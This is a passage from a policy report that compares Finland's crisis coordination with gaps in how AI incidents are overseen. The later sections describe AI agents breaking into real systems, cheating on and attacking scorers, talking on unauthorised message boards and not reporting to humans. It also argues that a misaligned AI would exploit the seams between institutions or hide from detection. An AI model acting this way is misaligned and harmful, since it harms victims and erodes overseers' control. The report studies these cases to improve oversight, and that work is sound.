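For now, companies mainly cooperate through the National Emergency Supply Agency, which keeps reserves of essential goods and works with *pools*, groups of firms that plan together for disruptions in their industry. The pools help with split views, because a company usually notices a fault in its own network first. They also help with something close to a gap, because the state has to keep telephones working in a crisis but private firms own most of the equipment. The chief executive of Elisa, the telecommunications company that lost cables to both the *Eagle S* and the *Fitburg*, chairs the council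 that brings these firms and the authorities together. A new law clarified the agency's status as a public authority in April 2026, and every ministry now has a seat on a group that helps to supervise it, according to the agency's *New Security of Supply Act enters into force* (2026).

Finland has also run national defence courses since 1961. Senior officials, officers, politicians and business leaders spend several weeks together learning how the country would cope with a crisis. The courses make it more likely that a police chief who needs a helicopter knows whom to phone, though they give no one new powers. These contacts help with both overlaps and split views.

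### Lending equipment and powers

Sometimes the institution with the legal power to act lacks the people or equipment it needs, and another institution has them. A 2022 law lets the police ask the Defence Forces for both, with the police remaining in charge of the operation. Under a 2009 law, the police, Customs and the Border Guard can also carry out some tasks for each other. For example, a border patrol can deal with an urgent call if the nearest police car is an hour away.

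The Border Guard is the most unusual part of the system. It answers to the Interior Ministry, checks passports and runs the coast guard, but it also has military ranks and trains conscripts. The president can transfer its troops to the Defence Forces if national defence requires it. This narrows the gap between police and army, because the same people can do both kinds of work. China's coast guard has a similar advantage, but it answers to the military in peacetime too.

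These arrangements weaken the separation between soldiers and police, which protects people from their own government. To limit this, Finland keeps the police in charge when the army helps them and keeps the Border Guard under a civilian ministry in peacetime.

These arrangements do little to resolve conflicts between duties. At the Russian border in 2023, Finland had a clear lead ministry but still had to choose between closing the crossings and hearing every asylum claim.

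### How the agencies boarded the *Eagle S*

The seizure of the *Eagle S* is the best-known test of the system. The times below combine the court record with press reports.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2024, 12.26 pm | EstLink 2 breaks, and the grid operator Fingrid loses its connection |
| 3.20 pm | Finnish officials radio the ship to ask about its anchors |
| After about 6 pm | The Border Guard's patrol ship *Turva* closes in, and its crew sees the anchor chain hanging in the water |
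| 6.44 pm | The last of the four telecommunications cables has broken |
| Just after midnight | The tanker enters Finland's territorial sea |
| 26 December, 12.28 am | Armed teams reach it by helicopter |
| 28 December | The Border Guard helps to escort it to an inner anchorage near the port of Sköldvik |

Prime Minister Petteri Orpo authorised the interception, according to CBS News, while police and the National Bureau of Investigation watched from shore. The boarding teams came from the Helsinki police and the Border Guard, and the helicopters from the Border Guard and the Defence Forces, according to the police in *Police investigating incidents in the Gulf of Finland*. The teams expected that the crew might fight. *Finland's midnight operation* (Forsberg, 2024) cites sources who told the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* that the team was ready for battle.

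The police led both the joint operation and the criminal investigation. According to Traficom, the transport agency, it supported them along with the Border Guard, the Defence Forces and Customs. Each agency had different powers. Detectives questioned the crew on suspicion of aggravated criminal mischief and searched the seabed from the *Turva*, though bad weather hampered the search (*National Bureau of Investigation continues investigation into cable rupture*). Customs examined the cargo, and Traficom inspected the ship's safety. Finland could therefore hold the tanker for its safety defects even if the criminal case faltered.

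The legal basis for the boarding depended on where the ship was. The maritime lawyer Henrik Ringbom said that bringing it into territorial waters gave Finland greater jurisdiction, including the possibility of seizing it (Baltic Sentinel's *Swift Action by Finnish Authorities Prevented Cable-Sabotaging Tanker from Damaging Balticconnector Pipeline*). There, the police could probably use their ordinary powers to investigate a suspected crime, and the military helicopters could fly under the 2022 assistance law.

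The Finnish agencies worked together well once they had decided to stop the *Eagle S*, but the main delay came before that decision. Four of the five cables broke after the radio call, and the armed teams arrived twelve hours after the first break. Stopping the ship still mattered because it was heading towards another power cable and the Balticconnector gas pipeline. President Alexander Stubb said the damage would have been much worse if the ship had continued for another 12 minutes, according to The Maritime Executive's *Shadow Fleet Tanker May Have Been Minutes From Causing More Damage* (2025).

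A year later they used much the same method on the *Fitburg*. A Border Guard special unit boarded from a helicopter, the Defence Forces contributed NH90 helicopters, patrol ships stood by and the police took 14 crew members into custody, according to Militarnyi's *Finnish Special Forces Used Three Helicopters to Detain FITBURG Vessel*. The repeat operation suggests that the first success didn't depend only on who was on duty that Christmas.

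### Whether the system works

Most accounts of the system come from people who run it. The Security Committee wrote the 2025 strategy and concluded from the pandemic, the damaged infrastructure and the migration pressure that the Finnish approach is a solid foundation. Valtonen and Branders give a more academic account in *Tracing the Finnish Comprehensive Security Model*, though Vesa Valtonen used to be the Committee's secretary general. They find wide support for the approach in Finnish society, but also continuing difficulties with money and with the complexity of threats.

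*New ideas for total defence*, from the Polish think tank OSW, credits a political and public consensus with giving the Finnish authorities a firm basis to act. That consensus helps to explain why the system has lasted, but people can agree on a system that works badly. Exercises are better evidence of how well it works, because they show whether officials can carry out a plan together and what they lack. However, the organisers choose the scenarios, so exercises are unlikely to test a problem that nobody has anticipated.

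The pandemic was a harder test, with mixed results. The government had to declare a state of emergency. In April 2020, when supplies were short, the National Emergency Supply Agency bought masks that turned out to be unfit for hospital use, and its chief executive lost his job. Even so, Finland was better placed than a country that had no such agency and had to start from nothing.

Sweden's experience with cable incidents offers a rough comparison. It could do little about the *Yi Peng 3* in November 2024, but two months later its police, coast guard and armed forces took control of the *Vezhen* within about a day. Swedish institutions had hardly changed in between. The outcomes differed mostly because the *Yi Peng 3* stayed outside territorial waters, while the *Vezhen* entered them. Finland may have had similar luck with the *Eagle S*. OSW notes that a summit of Baltic leaders cited that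 operation as a model, but thinks it could be hard to repeat in other circumstances.

### Crises with several owners

The Finnish system works best when a crisis clearly belongs to one ministry. Damage to cables doesn't, and none of the 56 task titles mentions cables. A broken power cable affects energy supply, which belongs to the Economic Affairs Ministry, while a broken data cable affects communications, which belong to the Transport Ministry. The Interior Ministry oversees the police and the Border Guard, and the Defence Ministry oversees the navy. Preparing for biological threats involves eight ministries. Recovery after a crisis belongs to "all ministries and organisations", which suggests that their responsibilities overlap.

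In such cases the Prime Minister's Office coordinates, but each ministry keeps its own powers. Prime Minister Orpo could decide what to do about one tanker in an afternoon, but it would be harder to do the same every day for a year, with ministries competing for money and staff. The government seems to recognise this problem, because its strategy calls for special attention to clear leadership. It adopted a new model for managing security at government level in April 2026 and a National Security Concept in May (*Government of Finland issues resolution on National Security Concept*, 2026), but neither has yet been used in a long crisis.

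A single security ministry would not necessarily do better, because it would need to know about hospitals, power grids and banks, and would either duplicate the existing ministries or create new seams with them. Naming one person who can overrule ministers during a defined emergency would be a smaller change, but it would weaken the rule that the usual authority stays in charge.

Other countries may struggle to copy the system because it relies heavily on trust. Finland has about 5.6 million people, and a few thousand of them make most of the decisions that matter in a crisis. Many of these people have met on a course or an exercise. Germany has 16 state police forces and 15 times as many people, so it would need more formal rules to get the same result. Trust can also be lost when governments and staff change, so Finland has good reason to put much of the system into law.

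Coordination between Finnish agencies also can't extend Finnish law beyond the border. The dispute over who may try the *Eagle S* officers would have been the same even if every agency had acted perfectly. There is also a seam within Finland, because Åland, a self-governing and demilitarised group of islands between Finland and Sweden, runs some of its own crisis planning. According to the strategy, officials have to decide case by case where the islands' responsibility ends and the state's begins.

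### What the EU has borrowed

In October 2024 Sauli Niinistö, Finland's president until that March, published *Safer Together*, a report on Europe's preparedness that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had requested. The report applied much of the Finnish approach to the EU. Niinistö wanted governments to plan for every kind of threat together, from floods to war, and to involve companies and households. He recommended a joint assessment of risks, regular exercises, larger stockpiles and closer cooperation on intelligence. He also recommended that households be able to manage alone for 72 hours, as Finnish authorities already advised.

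The Commission adopted many of these ideas in its Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, whose 30 measures include the 72-hour target, exercises that bring together soldiers, police, firefighters and medical staff, and a hub to coordinate the EU's response to crises that affect several sectors. The Finnish government had lobbied for this and set out its position on the strategy that May (Finnish Government's *Ministerial Committee on European Union Affairs discusses EU Preparedness Union* (2025)). In July 2025 the Commission followed with a plan to stockpile essential goods and a proposal to expand the EU's civil protection system.

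The EU has found it easier to copy Finland's stockpiles and exercises than its rule about who leads. A Finnish prime minister can send the patrol ship *Turva* after a tanker, but the Commission has no patrol ships and no authority over national police or armies. The EU ambassadors' exercise in May 2026, more than a year after the strategy appeared, did not settle who would lead.

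## Gaps in AI oversight between agencies and countries

In Finland, the authority that normally handles a matter also leads in a crisis. That rule is hard to apply to an AI system that breaks into computers without anyone telling it to, because until recently no authority normally handled such cases. Many such cases occurred in 2026. An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as searching websites and running programs. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

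### Who can do what

Suppose a Californian developer hires a contractor to test an AI agent on rented cloud servers, and the agent gets onto the internet and copies files from a German engineering firm. The developer has records of what the agent did and can switch it off. The contractor knows how it set up the test, but it works for the developer and may have promised to keep the results secret. The cloud company can cut off the servers, but it doesn't know what the agent was supposed to be doing. The German firm normally has to tell its data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, but it may never notice that its files were copied.

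Cyber agencies could then help victims and warn others, AI institutes could study the model, and prosecutors could deal with any crimes. Prosecutors would have difficulty, however, because the main computer-crime laws in the United States and Britain punish people who intend to gain access without permission. A careless developer had no such intention, and an AI system can't be a defendant.

The table shows the main powers over the developer at the start of December 2026. "None" marks an empty cell.

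| Body | Inspect | Be told | Halt | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: AI institute (CAISI) | By agreement | Voluntary reports | None | None |
| US: cyber agency (CISA) | None | Voluntary reports | None | None |
| US: Federal Trade Commission | Can demand documents if it suspects unfair or deceptive conduct | None | Through a court or a settlement | Limited |
| US: State of California | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
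| EU: AI Office | Can demand documents and test models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Can restrict or withdraw a model | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| UK: AI Security Institute | By agreement | None | None | None |
| UK: cyber agency (NCSC) | None | Voluntary reports | None | None |
| EU and UK: data-protection authorities | If personal data are involved | Personal data breaches, from whoever held the data | Can stop unlawful use of personal data | Fines |
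| All three: police and prosecutors | With a court's permission | None | Through a court | If a person intended the break-in |

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body with powers over AI models as such in every column of the table. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, and they cover *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office's power to halt a model is limited, because it can take the model off the European market but can't easily stop it running in a Californian laboratory.

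The German firm would also struggle to bring a formal complaint. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints form does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A second channel is for insiders, and a third is for companies that build products on someone else's model. A firm hacked by an AI agent may not qualify for either, though it can still write to the AI Office.

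Britain has no general law on advanced AI models. Its AI Security Institute has experts who can test a model, but it depends on developers to give them access. The regulators that can compel developers to act, such as the data-protection regulator, mostly need some other legal ground to get involved.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the agency's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government gave to parliament.

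| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
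| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber office learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

No law seems to have required OpenAI to tell anyone by a particular date. Australia's data-breach scheme applies to personal information and puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, not on the intruder. Services Australia's plans also stated that it could not compel other organisations to tell it about breaches involving the login details it issues, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Of the 165 data breaches the agency itself reported to the privacy regulator from 2018–19 to 2024–25, it reported 117 at least 50 days after learning of them.

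Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more facts before it spoke to those affected. He said OpenAI had since learned to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

Four Australian government bodies had overlapping responsibilities. Services Australia owned the portal, the Signals Directorate had the technical expertise, the national cyber office coordinates responses to cyber attacks, and the AI Safety Institute studies systems like the one that had broken in. Services Australia treated the breach as an ordinary software weakness with a "low" impact. On 19 September someone in the responsible minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were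 advised". It hadn't, because its security staff had concentrated on checking and fixing the weakness.

That order made sense for fixing a vulnerable portal, but the AI Safety Institute had more reason to ask which other systems the agents had accessed. OpenAI has since confirmed that they accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government set up a taskforce to examine whether its procedures suit incidents of this kind. The government is also considering whether the breach was illegal and whether to make reporting compulsory, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

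### The Irregular tests

In 2026, Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can hack, ran tests for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in an environment of fictional companies. Irregular meant to keep the models offline, but a setup mistake gave them internet access, and models from all four developers got into real companies' systems. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. In one test, a fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed a password and entered the real company's service, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

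Each developer knew about its own tests, but only Irregular, the contractor, could see that four developers had the same problem. It told them in late July. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* reports that Irregular informed Google after discovering that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Laws on reporting AI incidents put the duty on developers, so Irregular could keep to its contracts and leave the reporting to its clients.

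The developers informed the public one at a time. Anthropic disclosed breaches on 30 July. Meta said in August that its model had neither escaped from a closed environment nor carried out a sophisticated attack (Haber.ba, *AI se oteo kontroli*). Google was the last to disclose, on 18 September, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* had found out (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

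Google says it notified the authorities and made sure that the three companies knew. It saw no need to tell the public, because the hacks had done the companies no harm (Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). That is defensible for a single incident, but other developers and testers could have learned from four incidents with a common cause, even if none did any damage. The volunteer's dilemma might lead us to expect that no one would speak up, but Anthropic came forward within days. Still, what others could learn depended heavily on which company was willing to speak.

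### Models used only inside a company

The agent in the Medicare case was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A law that takes effect only when a developer releases a model might not cover such an agent. The public can't see it, so the developer may be the only one with evidence of what it does.

The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that put a model on the European market, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't seem to describe an agent that reaches the internet by mistake. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU's investigation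 of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that the Act can reach internal use because a company that lets its own staff use a system has already put it into service. The Act could also apply if a company runs a system abroad and gives the output to employees in the EU. Opponents can respond that the exemption protects research, and that a company experimenting in private has not supplied anything to anyone. Apollo's reading fits a company that relies on an agent for its daily work better than one that is only testing it. The Medicare and Irregular incidents are closer to testing.

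OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated with the EU without settling whether the AI Act applies. Both had briefed the European Commission by 31 July, two days before its powers under the Act took effect, according to The Financial Express. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report after thousands of agents used a German website as a noticeboard (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026)). A company that expected a heavy fine might be more inclined to argue that the Act didn't apply.

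California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own use of their models. A large developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (METR (2026)). Developers assess these risks themselves, and SB 53 gives the state no inspectors to check their assessments.

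### What the new rules leave open

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and security and others about copyright (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter in which three research and campaign groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Until it does, the AI Office will often have to trust the answers it gets, even though it can ask better questions than any other regulator.

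#### American states

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists some events that count, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Opening files on a statistics portal would probably not have qualified. If it had, the report would have gone to California officials. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, they may pass reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients.

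New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, as METR notes. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the message would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, because the deadline starts only when the developer knows that something has happened. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE, unlike most of the rules it compares, doesn't protect whistleblowers, who can be the only source when a company stays silent.

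Illinois's SB 315 would help with the problem of self-declaration by requiring outside audits from January 2028. But an auditor that the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to lose the client, so much depends on who oversees the auditors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, went further. It would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety, and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. The approved bodies could compete on the expertise of their checks or on how easy they were to satisfy.

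#### Washington

In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) was still "sketching the problem space" for the US standards agency, NIST. By October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency had published detailed voluntary practices for developers, such as keeping logs that nobody can alter and investigating the cause of an incident before restarting a system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the practices define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. This definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, so it would cover far more than California's does.

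The definition excludes cases in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. Those cases need different remedies, but a company may not know at first whether an outsider was involved, much as Danish police couldn't tell a hobbyist's drone from a spy's.

President Donald Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The force told developers that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of its leaders is designing a system for reporting incidents. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It has 120 days,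 until mid-February 2027, to recommend what the government should do. It is looking for improvements that existing powers allow (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026), but those powers don't include a general right to inspect or halt a model.

Clayton also helps run a working group on the White House accord, a pledge on internal controls and outside audits that several AI companies signed in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. In November the Justice Department set up a task force aimed at foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Those categories don't cover an AI agent that acts without anyone's instructions.

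In September, the United States also announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. It could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. But each side can share only what it knows, and the US government still relies largely on companies to volunteer information. The channel also does not help third countries such as Australia.

### One overseer or several

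A single overseer would have seen the Irregular incidents as four reports of the same fault. Developers would have one deadline and one definition to follow, and Services Australia would have known whom to call. Officials would also find it harder to assume that someone else was dealing with the problem.

A single overseer can also fail. An industry seeking lenient treatment would have only one body to win over, which economists call *regulatory capture*. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force answer to the president and his chief of staff, so their priorities could change quickly, but California's reporting law would still apply. Competition can also reveal which approach works. Other states can copy New York's 72-hour rule if it produces useful reports, or keep the longer deadline if the reports are hasty and uninformative. In the Danske Bank case, American prosecutors secured a conviction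 after European supervisors had voted down a finding against two of their own members.

AI developers might also report incidents more openly if the body that receives the reports were separate from the one that punishes. A candid report sets out what failed and when engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that this could help a prosecutor or someone suing the company as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next incident. American aviation deals with this by having pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, while a different agency enforces the rules. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a company still shouldn't be able to escape punishment for serious negligence just by reporting it.

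A reasonable compromise would be to have one office receive every report and require it to alert the victim and the relevant agencies at once, while several bodies keep their powers to inspect and punish. Finland does something similar when it names a lead ministry and leaves the others in place. This would mostly fix the overlap. In the Medicare case, though, it could have saved at most nine of the 92 days that passed before the prime minister's office knew. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company took about two months to notice and told the police in early October, soon after finding out. A reporting deadline can't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident, so how often developers have to search their agents' records, and whether anyone outside the company can check that they have done it, may matter more.

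## Whether a misaligned AI would choose to act at the seams

In the Medicare and Irregular cases, divided responsibility slowed the response after AI agents had already broken in. A future system might also take the division into account when it decides where to act. The argument that a misaligned AI would do so is short:

1. A capable agent pursues its aims where it meets the least resistance.
2. Resistance is weakest at the seams between institutions.
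3. A capable misaligned AI will therefore act at the seams.

The argument leaves out that an AI would have to recognise seams and be able to reach them, just as a burglar who prefers unguarded houses has to know which houses are unguarded and be able to get to them. Its conclusion also doesn't distinguish seeking out seams from ending up at one by trial and error. Seeking them out is more worrying because a system that understands why a seam helps can look for others it has never tried.

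Human history gives the argument some support. Ransomware groups want money, China wants control of reefs, and Lukashenko was in a dispute over sanctions, yet all seem to have used limits on what their opponents could do. If attackers with such different aims make similar choices, an AI with unfamiliar aims might make them too. But deliberate choice looked likely in only five of the twelve cases scored earlier. All twelve were also on the list because somebody had already noticed a seam. A fair sample would include attacks on places with one clear owner, such as ordinary bank robberies.

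### Loopholes in instructions

There is good evidence that AI systems look for easier routes. In *reward hacking*, a system earns credit for a task without doing it as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. In a more recent case, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software broke into the testing system, copied the original and handed it in. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind became more common during one of its training runs, and that the training then reinforced it.

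Exploiting ambiguous wording is closer to what a lawyer does. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told language models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as they could while complying with the user's requests. When the user asked for "some", handing over a single ring technically complied, although the user almost certainly wanted more. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B handed over just one object in 318 of 480 trials. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also used the loophole, while most of the other models handed over more. All but the smallest models could identify what the user meant, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

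Another test used rules with two possible readings. In one card game, a player earned 10 points if a card was "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. A heart-shaped black card with an H earns 10 points on one reading and 90 on the other. Choi and colleagues showed the models each rule twice, with the point values swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would score 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger models tended to score above 50, which means they often switched to whichever reading earned more points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most, but scored far below 100. In a similar test with tax rules, many models predicted that the government would prefer them to pay less, so they may not have counted the lower payment as a loophole.

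The most useful finding for seams is that the circumstances mattered little. Llama usually gave away one object whether it had 10 or 10,000, and whether they were cheap or expensive. In 36 short stories, whether the request came from a boss, an equal or a subordinate made no consistent difference to the models. It does affect people's behavior, since a boss can punish them. An agent looking for seams has to consider who can respond and what they can do, and these models showed no sign of doing so. However, they faced no consequences in the stories, because each model gave one answer and received no feedback. The prompts in the first two tests also gave the models their goals, so the results don't show what a model would do with goals of its own.

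### Loopholes in the law

*Human Indignity* (2018) warned that a superintelligent AI running a company could find "zero-day law exploits". In computing, a *zero-day* is a flaw that the people who would fix it don't yet know about. The security expert Bruce Schneier has since argued more broadly that AI will find loopholes in tax codes, financial rules and other social systems faster than people can close them.

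*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tries to measure this ability. It defines a legal zero-day as a newly discovered flaw that causes serious disruption at once, without a court case, and takes weeks or months to repair. Its main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that several members held a second citizenship under another country's law, sometimes without knowing it. The deputy prime minister had to leave parliament, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. The seam was partly between countries, because an Australian politician's right to sit depended on foreign rules that nobody had checked.

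For the test, volunteer lawyers took existing laws and made small, plausible changes that broke something important. In one case, slightly narrowing a definition legalized conduct the law was supposed to prohibit. Six models received the original and altered versions and had to find the damage. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. The worst succeeded 1.9% of the time.

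These scores are less reassuring than they look. The models date from spring 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. A model that found a genuine flaw other than the planted one also got no credit. On the other hand, the lawyers had cut the laws down to the relevant sections, which made the search easier. The prompt also asked the models to help the office that drafts Australia's laws, and a model that can find a flaw for a drafter may have no tendency to exploit one.

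The same ability could help governments close seams. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a system that exposed loopholes in one case study and suggests checking every new law this way. The system's main weakness was that language models were poor at turning legal text into formal rules.

Many seams don't appear in legal texts. Someone who read every Danish and Estonian banking law would not have learned that each supervisor was waiting for the other to inspect Danske's branch. To find such seams, an AI would have to learn how officials behave in practice, and much of that is never written down. An agent with access to an organisation's email might learn this more easily than a foreign spy would.

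### How an AI's position differs from a state's

An AI agent starts on computers that its developer owns or rents, so the first seams it meets are likely to be inside the developer. OpenAI had such a seam in late May 2026, when one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal software store, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders of that response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Engineers rebuilt the store, testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs like this. OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules about which teams must respond and who can stop a test.

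An AI also has no safe haven like the one Russia gives ransomware groups, because every computer it runs on belongs to somebody who can switch it off. When OpenAI's agents took over a server that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, Hugging Face contacted Modal to have them locked out. An AI would be harder to remove if it had copied itself to machines in many countries, or if a government protected it because it was useful, but both possibilities are speculative.

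Exposure can also be worse for an AI than for a state. Russia carries on after other governments blame it for sabotage, but a developer can shut a model down or retrain it. In the choice model's invented example, raising the penalty for failure from 20 to 90 makes the attack at the seam not worth attempting unless the chance of detection falls from 80% to below about 33%. A system in that position would have more reason to hide than to look for a place where two agencies disagree.

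This assumes that the AI cares about being shut down, and some agents seem to care little. During the Hugging Face attack, agents risked ending their own runs to gather information for others, often when they had little time left. If an AI loses nothing by being caught, it has reason to try an attack anywhere, though the attack is still most likely to succeed at a seam.

Speed may matter more than unclear responsibility. Early on 11 July, OpenAI's agents found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. By that afternoon they could run their own commands there, and by the next morning they had spread through much of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had a clear duty to protect its own servers, but it didn't shut the agents out until 13 July.

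Suppose one agency needs six hours to stop an attack, and two agencies that first argue about responsibility need six days. An attack that takes an hour succeeds in either case, but one that takes two days succeeds only against the two agencies. A very fast AI therefore gains little from seams when it has an aim it can achieve quickly, such as obtaining a file, and more when its aim takes weeks, such as building up money or influence.

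### Three incidents in July 2026

#### Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some exercises were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

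METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which tests AI models, concluded that the attacking agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas early reports, including Fortune (2026), said they were looking for answers to the exercises. Agents had already found a way to produce the flags by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check their records and reject any flag they hadn't earned. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

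METR used an AI system to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted passwords or equipment that the group could share. No category concerned who was responsible for stopping them. This is weak evidence against such a motive, because METR wasn't testing for one and didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

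The agents' reasoning about their opponents is more informative. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to avoid human attention. An agent that hardly considers the people who might respond is unlikely to seek out targets where those people disagree about whose job it is to respond. However, METR relied on AI to search about 1,300 long records, so it may have missed some examples.

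The agents' next move is also evidence that they were not seeking out seams between institutions. Between 13 and 19 July they broke further into OpenAI's own network, where one company had full power to stop them. They may have gone there because it was within reach.

A seam did help the agents, though. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI, which had the agents' records, didn't connect it to them until the 20th. For several days, each company could see only part of the attack.

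There was something like an overlap among the agents. Many knew that the attack was out of bounds, and a few refused to take part. But METR found at most six that considered telling a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or posted on the message board instead. One carried on because the task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it".

#### Anthropic and Irregular

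Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's part in the Irregular tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had led to a setup mistake that gave the models internet access. No model had chosen this seam between the two companies, and the models' instructions said that they had no internet access.

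The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing harmful software would be wrong on the real internet, but then mistakenly concluded that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the software. The newest model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, stopped once it realised that its target was real.

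Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The company was judging its own products, but its explanation is plausible because the models had been told to break into something and didn't know where the exercise ended.

#### The UK AI Security Institute

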